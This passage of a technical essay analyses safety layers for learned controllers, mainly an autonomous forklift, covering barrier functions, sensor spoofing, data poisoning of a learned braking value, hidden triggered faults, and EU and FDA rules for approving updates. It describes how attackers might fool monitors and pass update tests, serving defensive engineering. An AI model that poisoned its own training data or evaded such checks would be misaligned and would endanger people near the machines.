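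That argument depends on knowing the states from which the backup works. Nesti and colleagues calculated this region from a model of the pendulum, then varied the model's parameters by 5% in simulation. The backup handled every point they sampled on the region's edge, though they admit that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. A proof would also need the monitor to test the predicted next state instead of the present one, because a single bad command can carry the rod from a safe state to one the backup can't recover from before the next check. They left this step out because computing time was short, the calculated region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments. An assessor would probably want it included.

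Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a cautious region also restricts the learned controller, which gets only as much freedom as the backup's certified region allows. They widen the region by giving each mobile robot several backup controllers and calculating during operation which of them can rescue the robot from its present situation. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

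### Checking that a safe stop remains possible

A predictive safety filter examines each command before the machine carries it out. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, give the procedure:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The filter predicts where the command would take the machine, and searches for further commands that would bring it from there to a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.
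3. If the search succeeds, the machine carries out the command and stores the rest of the sequence as a backup plan.
4. If it fails, the filter looks for the most similar command for which a plan exists.
5. If there is no such command either, the machine follows the plan it stored earlier.

The stored plan is what makes the guarantee last. A machine that starts with a plan will always have one.

Suppose the forklift drives at 1.8 m/s, a pallet stands 1.9 m ahead, and the planner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² for the next 0.1 s. The truck would cover 0.185 m in that time and reach 1.9 m/s. On a wet floor it would then travel another 0.57 m while reacting and 1.20 m while braking. The total is 1.96 m, which is 6 cm too far. The filter therefore cuts the acceleration to about 0.6 m/s². This leaves about half a centimetre to spare, and the truck must start stopping after the 0.1 s.

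Wabersich and Zeilinger's proof assumes that a linear model describes the machine, that every disturbance stays within known limits, and that the filter has access to the machine's full state. On the forklift, an oil spill would break the second assumption, and a false distance reading would break the third.

### The control barrier function

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state of the machine. The number is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. The filter allows a command only if

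dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the limit itself h may not fall at all.

For a one-dimensional case, let the truck approach a wall at speed v, with a distance d still to go, and suppose it must stay at least 0.5 m away. Then h = d − 0.5. The distance shrinks at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ·(d − 0.5). With γ = 1 per second, it gives these limits:

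| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |

The planner may command any speed below the limit, and the filter reduces any higher speed to the limit. Even a truck that always drives at the limit never gets closer than 0.5 m, because h shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

However, a real truck can't change its speed instantly. To follow the limit, it has to slow down at a rate of γ·v, which at 2 m/s is 2 m/s², more than the wet floor allows. With γ = 0.75, the required deceleration never exceeds 1.5 m/s², but the truck may drive at full speed only when it is at least 3.17 m from the wall. Engineers can do better by including the speed in the function. For example, h = d − 0.5 − v²/3 is the spare distance left after braking on a wet floor.

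| Safety layer | Assumption about the model | Assumption about disturbances | Assumption about the measured state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, as on the pendulum | The backup works everywhere in the calculated region | They can't carry the machine out of reach between two checks | The angle readings are correct |
| Predictive safety filter | A linear model describes the machine | They stay within a known range | The filter knows the full state |
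| Control barrier function, basic form | The equations of motion are exact | There are none | The filter knows the exact state |

None of these assumptions concerns the learned controller, so poisoning the controller cannot break the guarantee. An attacker has to break one of the assumptions in the table, and the one about the measured state is usually the easiest to attack from outside.

### A fixed 2 m field on the forklift

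The forklift can have a much simpler layer because stopping it is nearly always safe. A safety scanner monitors a protective field with a fixed length of 2 m. If anything enters the field, the truck brakes, whatever the learned planner commands. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s, the truck stops within the length of the field on any floor where it can brake at 1.43 m/s² or more.

The scanner's field isn't a complete safety layer by itself. At 2.5 m/s on a wet floor the truck needs 2.83 m to stop, so a planner that has learned to drive faster can cause an accident even if the scanner works. The layer also has to hold the speed at 2 m/s, which means it has to measure the speed. If it uses the same wheel sensor that used to supply the learning data, an attacker's magnetic device could make the sensor miss a quarter of its pulses. The layer would then register 2 m/s when the truck is doing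 2.67. At that speed the truck needs 3.17 m to stop on the wet floor, and it would hit a person at the far edge of the field at almost 1.9 m/s. The magnet therefore remains a danger even after the learned braking value is removed. A motor and gearbox that can't drive the truck faster than 2 m/s would remove that danger, at least on a level floor.

A certificate for this design covers the scanner, the safety controller, the brakes and the speed limit, on floors where the truck can decelerate at 1.43 m/s² or more. It doesn't cover the planner, which may deliver pallets to the wrong shelf or learn a route that takes twice as long. Other rules can still apply to the planner. For example, a planner that changes how often people enter the field would still be at usage level C in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

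On a dry floor the fixed field is 40 cm longer than necessary, which causes more needless stops. In narrow aisles, the owner can instead run the truck more slowly. At 1.78 m/s, a field of 1.6 m is long enough even on a wet floor, and the truck takes 16.9 s to cover a 30 m aisle instead of 15 s. If the warehouse can accept that delay, there is no strong case for letting the truck learn how well it brakes.

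Nesti and colleagues ran into the same drawback when they built a second system, a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s that drove through corridors about 2 m wide. Its safety layer uses only a LiDAR. The layer limits the speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle enters an outer zone and to 1 m/s in a middle zone. In the inner zone it stops the rover, and a person has to confirm the stop before the network may drive again. The rover didn't collide when the researchers sent it towards an obstacle at nearly full speed. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the layer triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

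Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller because full-sized ones would have caused many needless stops near the corridor walls. They justified this by noting that the network can't command more than 1 m/s. Then, to simulate an attack, they doubled the network's output. The rover still completed its 20 m course, and the layer capped its speed several times, but the justification for the small side zones no longer applied. A safety layer isn't really independent of the learned controller if the size of its zones depends on what that controller can command. The forklift's maker would have to size its field for the fastest speed the truck can physically reach, or separately enforce a lower speed limit.

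### When somebody falsifies the layer's own sensors

The simulated attack on the rover did not target its LiDAR, a VLP-16. D-SLAMSpoof deceived the same model with a laser, though not in a stop function. If an attacker can remove a person's reflections from the scanner's data, the safety layer detects no one in the field and the truck keeps driving. The main objection to fixed layers is that they prevent poisoning but not evasion.

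Speed readings have also been attacked in practice. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers set off a vehicle's anti-lock brakes by falsifying its encoder signals.

The maker still benefits from keeping the layer fixed, because the field is correct again at the next scan that has not been falsified. The direction of the error also matters, since a false obstacle only makes the forklift stop.

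### How many falsified sensors a machine can tolerate

More sensors are the obvious remedy, and control theorists have worked out how many are needed. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies machines in which up to s falsified sensors may report any values. Engineers don't know which sensors are falsified, but the set stays the same over time.

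A state is observable if engineers can calculate it from the sensor readings over time. When an attacker falsifies up to s sensors, engineers can still recover the true state if it stays observable no matter which 2s sensors they remove.

If an attacker controls s sensors, a safety layer must still be able to determine the machine's state after losing 2s sensors. Suppose two possible states would produce different readings on only 2s sensors. The attacker falsifies s of these to match the wrong state, while the other s match the right one. All the remaining sensors match both states, so the safety layer cannot tell which group is falsified. With one more sensor that distinguishes between the two states, the correct readings would outnumber the false ones.

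The forklift could have three sensors that all measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and brake when that distance falls below 2 m. If s is 1, removing any two sensors leaves one that still measures the distance, so the condition holds and the median of the three readings is reliable. If s is 2, the forklift would need five sensors.

| Situation | Readings (m) | Rule: use the median | Rule: use the shortest |
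|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 1.9 m, all sensors honest | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Person at 1.9 m, one falsified sensor | 1.9, 1.9, 5.0 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Person at 1.9 m, two falsified sensors in agreement | 1.9, 5.0, 5.0 | Hits the person | Brakes |
| Nobody there, one falsified sensor | 1.9, 5.0, 5.0 | Drives on, correctly | Brakes needlessly |

The readings in the last two rows are identical, so no program could use these numbers to tell the two situations apart. Adding a fourth distance sensor wouldn't make the median reliable when two sensors are falsified, because two correct readings against two false ones is still a tie.

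How many falsified sensors a machine can tolerate depends on what each sensor measures as well as on how many there are. Suppose a truck has two position sensors and three speed sensors. An error in its assumed starting position would show up only on the two position sensors, so if somebody falsifies one of them, the truck's controller can't determine which is correct. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems tolerate the largest possible number of falsified sensors, which is just under half. "Almost all" is used in a technical sense that allows exceptions, and this truck is one of them. Real machines are often exceptions too, because engineers tend to choose each sensor to measure one thing.

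The median is arguably the wrong rule for a stop function. Using the shortest reading protects a person as long as one of the three sensors gives a correct reading, but it also lets anyone who can falsify one sensor stop the truck. A false stop is a nuisance in a warehouse but could cause a pile-up on a motorway, where the median would seem the better rule.

The same idea works for more complicated machines. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) covers systems whose state stays observable when any s sensors are removed, but not always when 2s are removed. If the model is exact, the readings narrow the state to a finite list of candidates, and a barrier-function filter allows only commands that are safe for all of them. The vehicle stays safe as long as such a command exists, which is hard to check in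 advance. For the forklift, braking is nearly always such a command.

In a simulation, a small vehicle with five sensors, two of them falsified, had to stay inside a band 6 m wide. The filter kept it inside, whereas without the filter it left the band while its remote controller detected nothing abnormal. Any three of the five sensors are enough to calculate the vehicle's state, except when it stands still or keeps driving parallel to one of the coordinate axes. That exception would be a problem for a forklift, which spends much of its day driving straight along an aisle.

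Measurement and modelling errors weaken the result further. If unfalsified sensors determine the state to within 5 cm, the general method guarantees an estimate only within 20 cm of the truth, even when the state stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. The guarantee is tighter for the three distance sensors, because when one is falsified, the median always lies between the other two readings.

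Finding the state can also become slow. If six of twenty sensors are falsified, there are 38,760 possible combinations to check, and the general problem is NP-hard. For linear systems, Tan and colleagues therefore calculate a cautious limit for the command directly from the readings, without first finding the state. They also warn that a majority vote can select the attacker's false state if falsified sensors outnumber intact ones for some part of the calculation.

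### Why three identical scanners may count as one

All these results take s as known, but its value is an assumption about what an attacker can reach and can't be found in a data sheet. A single laser might defeat three identical scanners mounted side by side on the truck's front, raising s from 0 to 3.

Diversity is the usual remedy for shared failures, which the beta factor measures for ordinary faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) counts both different algorithms and different kinds of sensor as diversity. According to *GURU*, design diversity is the established defence in the digital controls of nuclear plants.

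Combining different types of sensor has a drawback, because each type can fail in conditions that don't affect the others. Suppose the forklift takes the median of readings from a laser scanner, a radar and a camera. In a dark aisle, the camera may miss a person even without an attack. The median can tolerate only one wrong reading, so an attacker who also deceives the scanner can make the truck drive on. So s has to include both falsified sensors and those that are wrong for other reasons, and a maker should work out how many sensors it needs for the worst conditions in the warehouse.

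### Why an error bound for noise doesn't cover an attacker

Barrier functions can allow for imperfect measurements. If the measured distance is wrong by at most ε, the filter subtracts ε before it calculates the permitted speed:

v ≤ γ·(measured distance − ε − 0.5)

A scanner error of up to 5 cm means the field has to be 1.98 m long instead of 1.93 m, which still fits within 2 m. Adding this margin is sound engineering for noise, because engineers can measure how noisy a scanner is.

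An attacker can cause a larger error than the one measured. Fawzi and colleagues reject bounds of this kind for security because the disturbance is deliberate. If an attacker makes the scanner miss a person at 1.9 m and report the wall behind them at 10 m, the error is 8.1 m. Setting ε to 8.1 m would restore the guarantee, but the truck would then have to treat a wall 10 m away like a person in its field, and it would hardly ever move.

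An attacker can also do harm within the bound. Random errors partly cancel out, so averaging ten independent scans reduces a typical error of 5 cm to about 1.6 cm. But an attacker who shifts every scan by 5 cm in the same direction shifts the average by the full 5 cm. A maker that had shortened the field because of the averaging would have removed margin it needed.

A bound holds against an attacker only if something enforces it, as the gearbox does for the truck's speed. Nothing comparable limits the error in a distance reading.

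### Layers that adapt

Fixed layers are cautious because they are always set for the worst floor, the strongest wind or the heaviest load. Some researchers therefore let the layer learn. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, October 2026) presents a barrier-function filter for small drones that runs three programs side by side. The filter checks commands 100 times a second. Twice a second, a neural network updates its estimate of how the drone's motion differs from the basic model, for instance because of wind. Ten times a second, a third program estimates how wrong the network might be, and the filter allows for the worst case within that margin.

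The margin comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. In its simplest form, a program stores the network's last 99 errors, sorts them by size and uses the 90th smallest as the limit. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of staying within the limit. This holds however inaccurate the network is, because larger errors produce a wider margin.

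Statisticians call the "same mixture" condition exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. A drone's data don't satisfy it, because the wind changes and each moment resembles the one before. Pan and colleagues therefore give recent errors more weight. They offer two versions of the margin. The first estimates the true motion from successive positions, so its validity depends on how good that estimate is. The second avoids the estimate, but it needs known limits on how sharply the forces and the flight path can change, and it makes the drone fly considerably more cautiously.

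They tested the first version on a 38-gram quadrotor that flew figures of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. It had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle, and the target for the margin was 90%. The results are averages over five trials:

| Controller | Share of time too close | Average distance to the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier without a learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
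| Earlier adaptive barriers, two variants | about 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural barrier, learning in flight from 500 samples on | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural barrier, learning in flight from 2,400 samples on | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural barrier, trained beforehand, first stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural barrier, trained beforehand, second stage | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The new method works much better than the earlier adaptive ones. It let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust barrier did, but the drone crossed the limit 6 to 24 times as often. In the worst variant, the closest approach was typically about 12 cm inside the limit. In simulation, Pan and colleagues had set the target at only 60%, because a higher target made the drone too cautious at the start. They saw no collisions with the new method in those simulations.

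These violations are consistent with a 90% guarantee, but such a guarantee falls far short of functional safety. A forklift that makes 200 stops a day could exceed a 90% limit at 20 of them, though most of those would hurt nobody. A stricter target needs far more data. With 120 stored errors, the number the quadrotor kept, even the simple form of the method can't guarantee more than 99.2%. Guaranteeing that only one prediction in a million fails would require 999,999 stored errors, all from conditions like those of the next stop.

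An attacker who chooses the data can break the guarantee more thoroughly. Suppose the forklift predicts a deceleration of 2.0 m/s² everywhere, and 20 of its last 99 stops were on wet floors, where the prediction was wrong by 0.5 m/s². The 90th smallest error is 0.5 m/s², so the layer assumes a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² and sets a field of 1.93 m. If somebody uses a magnet to make 11 of the wet stops look dry, 90 of the 99 errors are close to zero. The margin nearly disappears, the field shrinks to about 1.6 m, and the truck's own check wrongly shows that the network has become more accurate.

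An employee could get the same result with accurate readings by provoking stops in a dry aisle until fewer than 10 of the last 99 were wet. Giving recent errors more weight makes this easier, since the employee only has to influence the latest stops. Limiting how sharply the forces may change doesn't help, because the false readings look smooth and normal. The method needs the next stop to resemble the stored ones, but the attacker can choose when the next stop will be different.

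Pan and colleagues designed their method for wind and don't claim that it resists attacks. In the hardware trials, an external camera system measured the quadrotor's position, so the results don't show how the method performs with false sensor data. An adaptive layer makes sense for the forklift only within an approved parameter set, where learning may lengthen the field beyond 2 m but never shorten it.

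### Machines and moments without a safe stop

A stopped forklift needs no sensor to stay stopped, but an inverted pendulum falls over if its motor stops, and a quadrotor drops out of the air. The backup controllers for the pendulum and the quadrotor therefore have to keep working, with correct measurements throughout. An attacker who falsifies the pendulum's angle readings corrupts the input to the network, the monitor and the backup at once. Secure state estimation therefore matters much more for these machines than for the forklift.

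Sometimes even the forklift cannot stop in time. If a person steps out from behind a rack 1 m ahead on a wet floor, the truck has 40 cm left to brake after its reaction time and hits them at almost 1.7 m/s. A longer field wouldn't help, because the person isn't in it until they step out. To stop in time, the truck would have to pass such places at no more than 1.34 m/s. Applying that limit everywhere would cut its speed by a third, and applying it only near rack ends would depend on the truck's position estimate, which laser attacks can shift by metres. A railing that keeps people from stepping out so close to the truck may be the better safety measure.

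Hard braking can be dangerous too. If a tall load slides off the forks when deceleration exceeds 1 m/s², the truck needs 2.6 m to stop from 2 m/s without dropping it. With a 2 m field, the truck would either drop the load or hit the person. From 1.72 m/s, it could stop within the field and keep the load on the forks. The safety layer therefore needs either a load sensor, whose readings an attacker might falsify, or a speed limit of 1.72 m/s for every load.

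## Approving changes to a controller already in use

Even a safety layer that doesn't learn sometimes has to change. The forklift's maker may discover that a batch of tyres hardens with age and grips badly in the wet, or that customers carry taller loads than expected. The maker will also want to improve the parts that learn. It needs a rule for which changes require new approval, and from whom.

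Suppose the maker has 1,000 trucks in use and retrains their braking value once a month from pooled data. The value sets the length of the protective field. An authority could forbid such learning, re-certify each version, approve a plan of changes in advance, or approve the learning process itself.

### Four policies

If the authority forbids learning after release, every truck keeps running the tested version, and an attacker can't later alter it through its sensors. This policy is the easiest to enforce, but it does nothing about false data already in the training set. It also leaves the protective field too short as the tyres wear, unless a technician notices and adjusts the value by hand, perhaps with fewer checks than an automatic update would get.

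Re-certifying each version means that an independent person checks what the controller has learned from the data before the trucks use it. It also delays changes that make people safer. If tyre wear cuts the braking to 1.3 m/s² in the wet, the field is 21 cm too short, as in the earlier example. If approval takes six weeks, the fleet drives about 580,000 hours with the field too short. A sensible version of this policy would let the maker lengthen the field at once and require approval only to shorten it.

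Under an approved plan, the maker specifies in advance what may change, within what range, and which tests every new version must pass. The assessor approves the plan once, and the maker can then release versions without further approval. This is quick and stops the maker from lowering the pass mark for a version it favours. However, the maker judges each version itself, and an attacker who learns the pass marks can keep the effects of an attack just within them.

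Of these policies, only approving the learning process can keep up with a truck that updates itself after every stop, about every four minutes. Its supporters can point to human drivers, who keep learning after they get a licence without weekly re-examination, but the comparison isn't very convincing because a fleet update, unlike a single driver, can pass a bad habit to 1,000 trucks overnight.

The assessor would also have to show that no data, genuine or false, could lead to an unsafe value. For the forklift, a ceiling of 1.5 m/s² makes this possible, but then the safety comes from the ceiling, and the quality of the learning process hardly matters.

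The plan seems the best of the four for the monthly braking value. It requires each value learned from the data to pass a test before the trucks use it, and urgent corrections don't have to wait for a committee.

### Planned changes in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a hook for such a plan in Article 3(16), which defines a "substantial modification". A change is one only if all of the following are true:

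1. Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
2. The manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Under Article 18, whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the conformity assessment. A warehouse owner who raises the truck's top speed to 2.5 m/s, and therefore needs a scanner with a longer range, would probably legally become its manufacturer. The maker's monthly updates are not substantial modifications if the maker planned them, because they then fail the definition's second condition.

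The rules on type-examination certificates have no exception for planned changes. The maker must inform the notified body of every modification to the approved type that may affect conformity, and the notified body must approve it in an addition to the certificate. The maker's best way to avoid a new approval for each change is to define the type broadly enough from the start. If the approved type includes every braking value from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s², a move from 1.4 to 1.45 doesn't modify the type. The certificate must also state any conditions attached to it, so a notified body could make the monthly tests a condition. The regulation has no procedure for this, and the first notified body to agree would be taking a risk.

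Full quality assurance provides a less strict basis for approving changes, closer to approving the learning process. The maker's quality system must describe the tests the maker carries out before, during and after manufacture, and how often. Monthly tests of a new braking value could be among them, but the procedure covers designing and building machines, and little of it fits a truck already working at a customer's site.

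A certificate can also come up for review even if no truck has changed. Notified bodies must keep up with the state of the art and decide whether developments require further investigation of an approved type. A published attack on the truck's wheel sensors could be such a development.

The AI Act addresses learning more directly. Under Article 43(4), if a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, a change to the system and its performance isn't a substantial modification as long as the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation (quoted in Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, 2025, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre). *Recital 128* in the preamble, as published by the European Commission, adds that the change must also have been assessed during the conformity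 assessment. This is stricter than the Machinery Regulation, where the test is only whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change.

However, machinery makers can no longer rely on that sentence. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and Article 43 isn't among the provisions that the Commission must carry over by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary on the change, concludes that in principle a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This saves work but also removes a clear rule on planned learning.

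Part of the rule may still apply indirectly, because the provisions on the list include the AI Act's requirements for technical documentation, in which providers describe changes determined in advance. From 2028 a forklift maker might therefore have to describe its controller's planned learning, with no provision setting out the description's legal effect. The Commission could fix this by adding a sentence to its delegated act.

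### Can poisoned drift count as planned?

Suppose faked stops raise a truck's braking value from 1.5 to 1.83 m/s². The maker had planned for the value to change, and the approved update rule changed it. The maker's lawyer could therefore argue that this was a planned change with an unfortunate result.

The wording of Article 3(16) gives this argument more support than it deserves, because a change is substantial only if the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it. EU law requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable attacks. On a literal reading, a manufacturer that carefully lists poisoning in its hazard analysis has foreseen it, so a change caused by poisoning would no longer be substantial. A more sensible reading of "foreseen" is foreseen as part of the machine's normal life. The regulation uses the word this way when it includes digital modifications "foreseen by the manufacturer"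 in a machine's lifetime.

Nobody could reliably apply an alternative test that counts a change as planned only if genuine stops caused it. Nobody can tell from the value itself what caused it, and people who provoke stops in a dry aisle supply genuine data.

Judging a change by its outcome works better. Article 43(4) suggests this approach because it requires the provider to determine changes in the system's performance as well as in the system. A plan that allows values from 1.0 to 1.5 covers a poisoned value of 1.4, which the maker has already shown to be safe on the floors it tested. The plan doesn't cover 1.83, whatever the cause. The drawback is that the maker must be able to say in advance which outcomes are safe.

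Even an unplanned value of 1.83 may not be a substantial modification, because the truck needs only its old value restored, not a new guard. This matters little in practice, because the definition mainly determines who is responsible for a changed machine. A maker that has reason to believe its trucks no longer meet the safety requirements must correct, withdraw or recall them immediately, and must inform the authorities if the trucks endanger people.

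### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves plans of this kind, called predetermined change control plans, for medical devices. Congress authorized this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts, and the table shows how each applies to the forklift.

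| Part of the plan | What it contains | What the forklift's maker might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | One braking value for the whole fleet, between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s², once a month |
| Modification protocol | How the maker collects data, retrains, tests each version and installs it | Braking trials on a wet test strip, with a pass mark fixed in advance |
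| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls them | A longer field causes more hard stops, so the maker also tests with tall loads |

The FDA also asks whether updates happen automatically and whether all devices get the same update. If a truck adjusted itself to its own warehouse, the changes would be automatic and local, the hardest kind to test beforehand. A maker that doesn't follow its plan may have to apply for approval again.

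Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing about general-purpose AI models, doubt that plans can cover much further training. They say a developer could in principle calculate in advance how much a given amount of further training may change a model's behaviour, but they know of no technique for this and don't expect one soon. For small networks, some methods already do something similar by proving that every set of weights within a region is safe.

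Their doubt is a serious problem for anyone who wants to approve the learning process alone. It is less of a problem for an FDA-style plan, because the maker only has to test the next version before release, not predict it. But some properties are very hard to test.

### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose the maker wants to show, by running a new version, that it stays within the PL d limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁶, the maker needs a trial so long that a worse version would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through it:

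e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

A thousand machines running day and night reach the required 3 million hours in 125 days. The forklifts don't run around the clock, so they need a little over seven months. A single failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

The hours count only if they all belong to one unchanged version. The table shows what a fleet of 1,000 trucks can establish without a single failure:

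| How often the braking value changes | Hours on one version | Failure rate that the trial rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Not for seven months | 3 million | Above 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Every month | 417,000 | Above 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Every week | 96,000 | Above 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| After every stop, on each truck separately | 0.07 | Above 43 per hour |

With monthly updates, the trial supports only a dangerous failure rate in the range of PL b. Updating after every stop leaves an upper bound of 43 dangerous failures an hour, which is useless as evidence because no truck fails that often.

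The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles later use and that somebody notices every dangerous failure. The second assumption is optimistic, because a field that is 20 cm too short harms nobody until a person steps in at its far edge, so the fault can go unlogged for weeks. If people notice only one dangerous failure in a hundred, the fleet needs 300 million hours, which takes 60 years.

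Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, made the classic form of this argument about software in 1993. They considered much stricter targets, such as aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. A single test system would have to run for about 342,000 years to support that figure.

Littlewood and Strigini also put the point in terms of belief. If every failure rate seems equally plausible before the trial, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is T/(T + t). A version that has just completed three million hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving three million more.

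One reply is that assessors already have some evidence about a version before it runs. Suppose reviews and proofs justify 90% confidence that the version has no dangerous fault, and that if it does have one, its failure rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour. Then 750,000 hours without a failure, or eight weeks of fleet operation, raise the confidence to 95%. But someone has to justify the 90% again for each version. The standards rely on much the same idea when they prescribe reviews and documentation for software instead of a three-million-hour test.

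The other reply is to carry hours over from earlier versions by proving that the new one is similar. This partly works for the forklift when the braking value is lowered. A version with a braking value of 1.4 always has a longer field than one with 1.5, so its field is long enough in every situation where the old one was. The old hours therefore count towards the new version for the risk of running into somebody, but not for the risk of dropping a load, because a longer field causes more hard stops. For a neural network, the maker would need a proof about how the two versions differ on every input, and such a proof is rarely available.

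Neither reply helps much with attacks. Three million hours of ordinary operation cover only ordinary conditions, and an attacker can present the truck with something else. If poisoned data have given a network a hidden fault that only one particular pattern triggers, that version will pass the trial as easily as one trained on clean data, as long as the attacker keeps the pattern away from the trucks until the trial is over.

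### An update gate for the forklift

Since running time can't settle the matter, the plan depends on its update gate, the set of tests that a newly learned version must pass before it may control the machine. Suppose the forklift's gate allows only braking values from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s². The main remaining danger is then the one from the hazard analysis, in which false samples of 1.5 m/s² hide ageing tyres and keep the field from growing.

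| Step | What the maker does | Which poisoning it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Accepts only samples signed by a known truck, with time, tyre type and load | A magnet beside a genuine sensor, or stops that somebody provokes on a dry floor |
| Quarantine | Holds samples for a month, and holds unusual ones until another sensor confirms them | Slow poisoning with samples that look normal |
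| Fixed tests | Compares the new field with stopping distances measured on a test track | Anything that depends on a floor or tyre missing from the track |
| Comparison with the approved version | Looks for differences from the last version an assessor has seen | Poisoning that prevents a necessary change |
| Staged release | Installs the version on 10 trucks, then 100, then all | Effects that are rare, or that wait for a trigger |
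| Rollback | Restores a safe version after an alarm | Poisoning that sets off no alarm |

Approval depends mostly on the fixed tests, so the maker should protect them. It should measure stopping distances with a tape or an external laser, not with the truck's wheel sensors, and people who can edit the learning data shouldn't be able to edit the tests. Otherwise, someone could falsify the data and then change the tests so that the controller still passes.

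Using the same tests every month gradually weakens them. Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If an attacker gets a bad version tested every month for five years, the chance that at least one of the 60 passes is 95%. This is a problem for a network that the maker tests on a sample of images, so the maker should replace part of the sample regularly. It doesn't affect the forklift's single number, because the field is either long enough for the measured distance or not.

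The gate's effectiveness also depends on which version it uses for comparison. If each value may differ from last month's by up to 0.05, an attacker can move it from a correct 1.3 back to 1.5 in four months without breaking the rule. If the limit instead applies to the difference from the approved 1.3, the value cannot exceed 1.35, and the field is at most 6 cm too short.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to measure such differences for networks. A developer can compare the behaviour of the two versions directly, by overall capabilities or answer by answer. The developer can also estimate the difference from indirect signs, such as the amount of data and computation used in retraining. Answer-by-answer comparison is by far the best method against poisoning. Two versions may each misjudge 50 of 1,000 test stops, but if the old one was too cautious on dry floors and the new one is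 not cautious enough on wet floors, this important change won't be visible in the totals. The indirect signs are easy to collect but could be badly misleading, because an attack that uses a few well-chosen false samples adds hardly any data or computation to the retraining.

Staged release catches crude errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, before they reach every customer, but it can't do much more. Ten trucks work about 960 hours in a week, and a week without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one per 320 hours, which is some 3,000 times the limit for PL d.

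Rollback can cause an accident if the designers make it too simple. Suppose the maker has correctly lowered the value from 1.5 to 1.3 because of the tyres. An attacker then fakes a series of alarms, the trucks automatically return to the previous version, and the field is 21 cm too short again. The stop function should therefore fall back to the longest approved field, 2.6 m, and leave it to a person to choose a shorter one.

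None of these steps reliably detects samples that hide the ageing tyres, because every truck seems to behave as before. A technician can detect the problem by measuring stopping distances on a wet strip of floor, and a learning fleet needs this inspection at least as much as a conventional one. If 59 trucks picked at random all stop within their fields, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the fleet have a field that is too short under those conditions.

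### Safety cases that change with the machine

A plan and a gate apply to new versions, but the approval also depends on assumptions that can fail between versions. A dynamic safety case is an assurance case that stays linked to data from machines in use. On the forklift, the claim that the field is long enough would depend on the assumption that trucks brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. If data from a truck show braking at only 1.3 m/s², the software marks the claim as unsupported and alerts the maker.

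Updating the safety case with sensor data is useful as long as the data is allowed only to weaken the case. If good readings could also strengthen it, an attacker could place a magnet near a truck's wheel to shorten its measured stopping distance and thereby strengthen its safety case.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft proposal from the company Wybe Labs, take the idea of continuous approval further. An authority certifies a region of acceptable states, and afterwards the machine's compliance depends on its distance from that region:

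Δ = the smallest distance between the present state and any point in the certified region

If the region for the forklift is 1.0 to 1.5 m/s², a braking value of 1.4 is inside it, so Δ = 0, while a value of 1.7 is 0.2 above its upper limit, so Δ = 0.2. Eide and Holt admit that nobody can calculate a single Δ for a real robot, so the authority has to choose several measurable signs instead. For machines that keep learning, they refer to the FDA's plans and measure the distance from a range of changes approved in advance, because the version number changes constantly.

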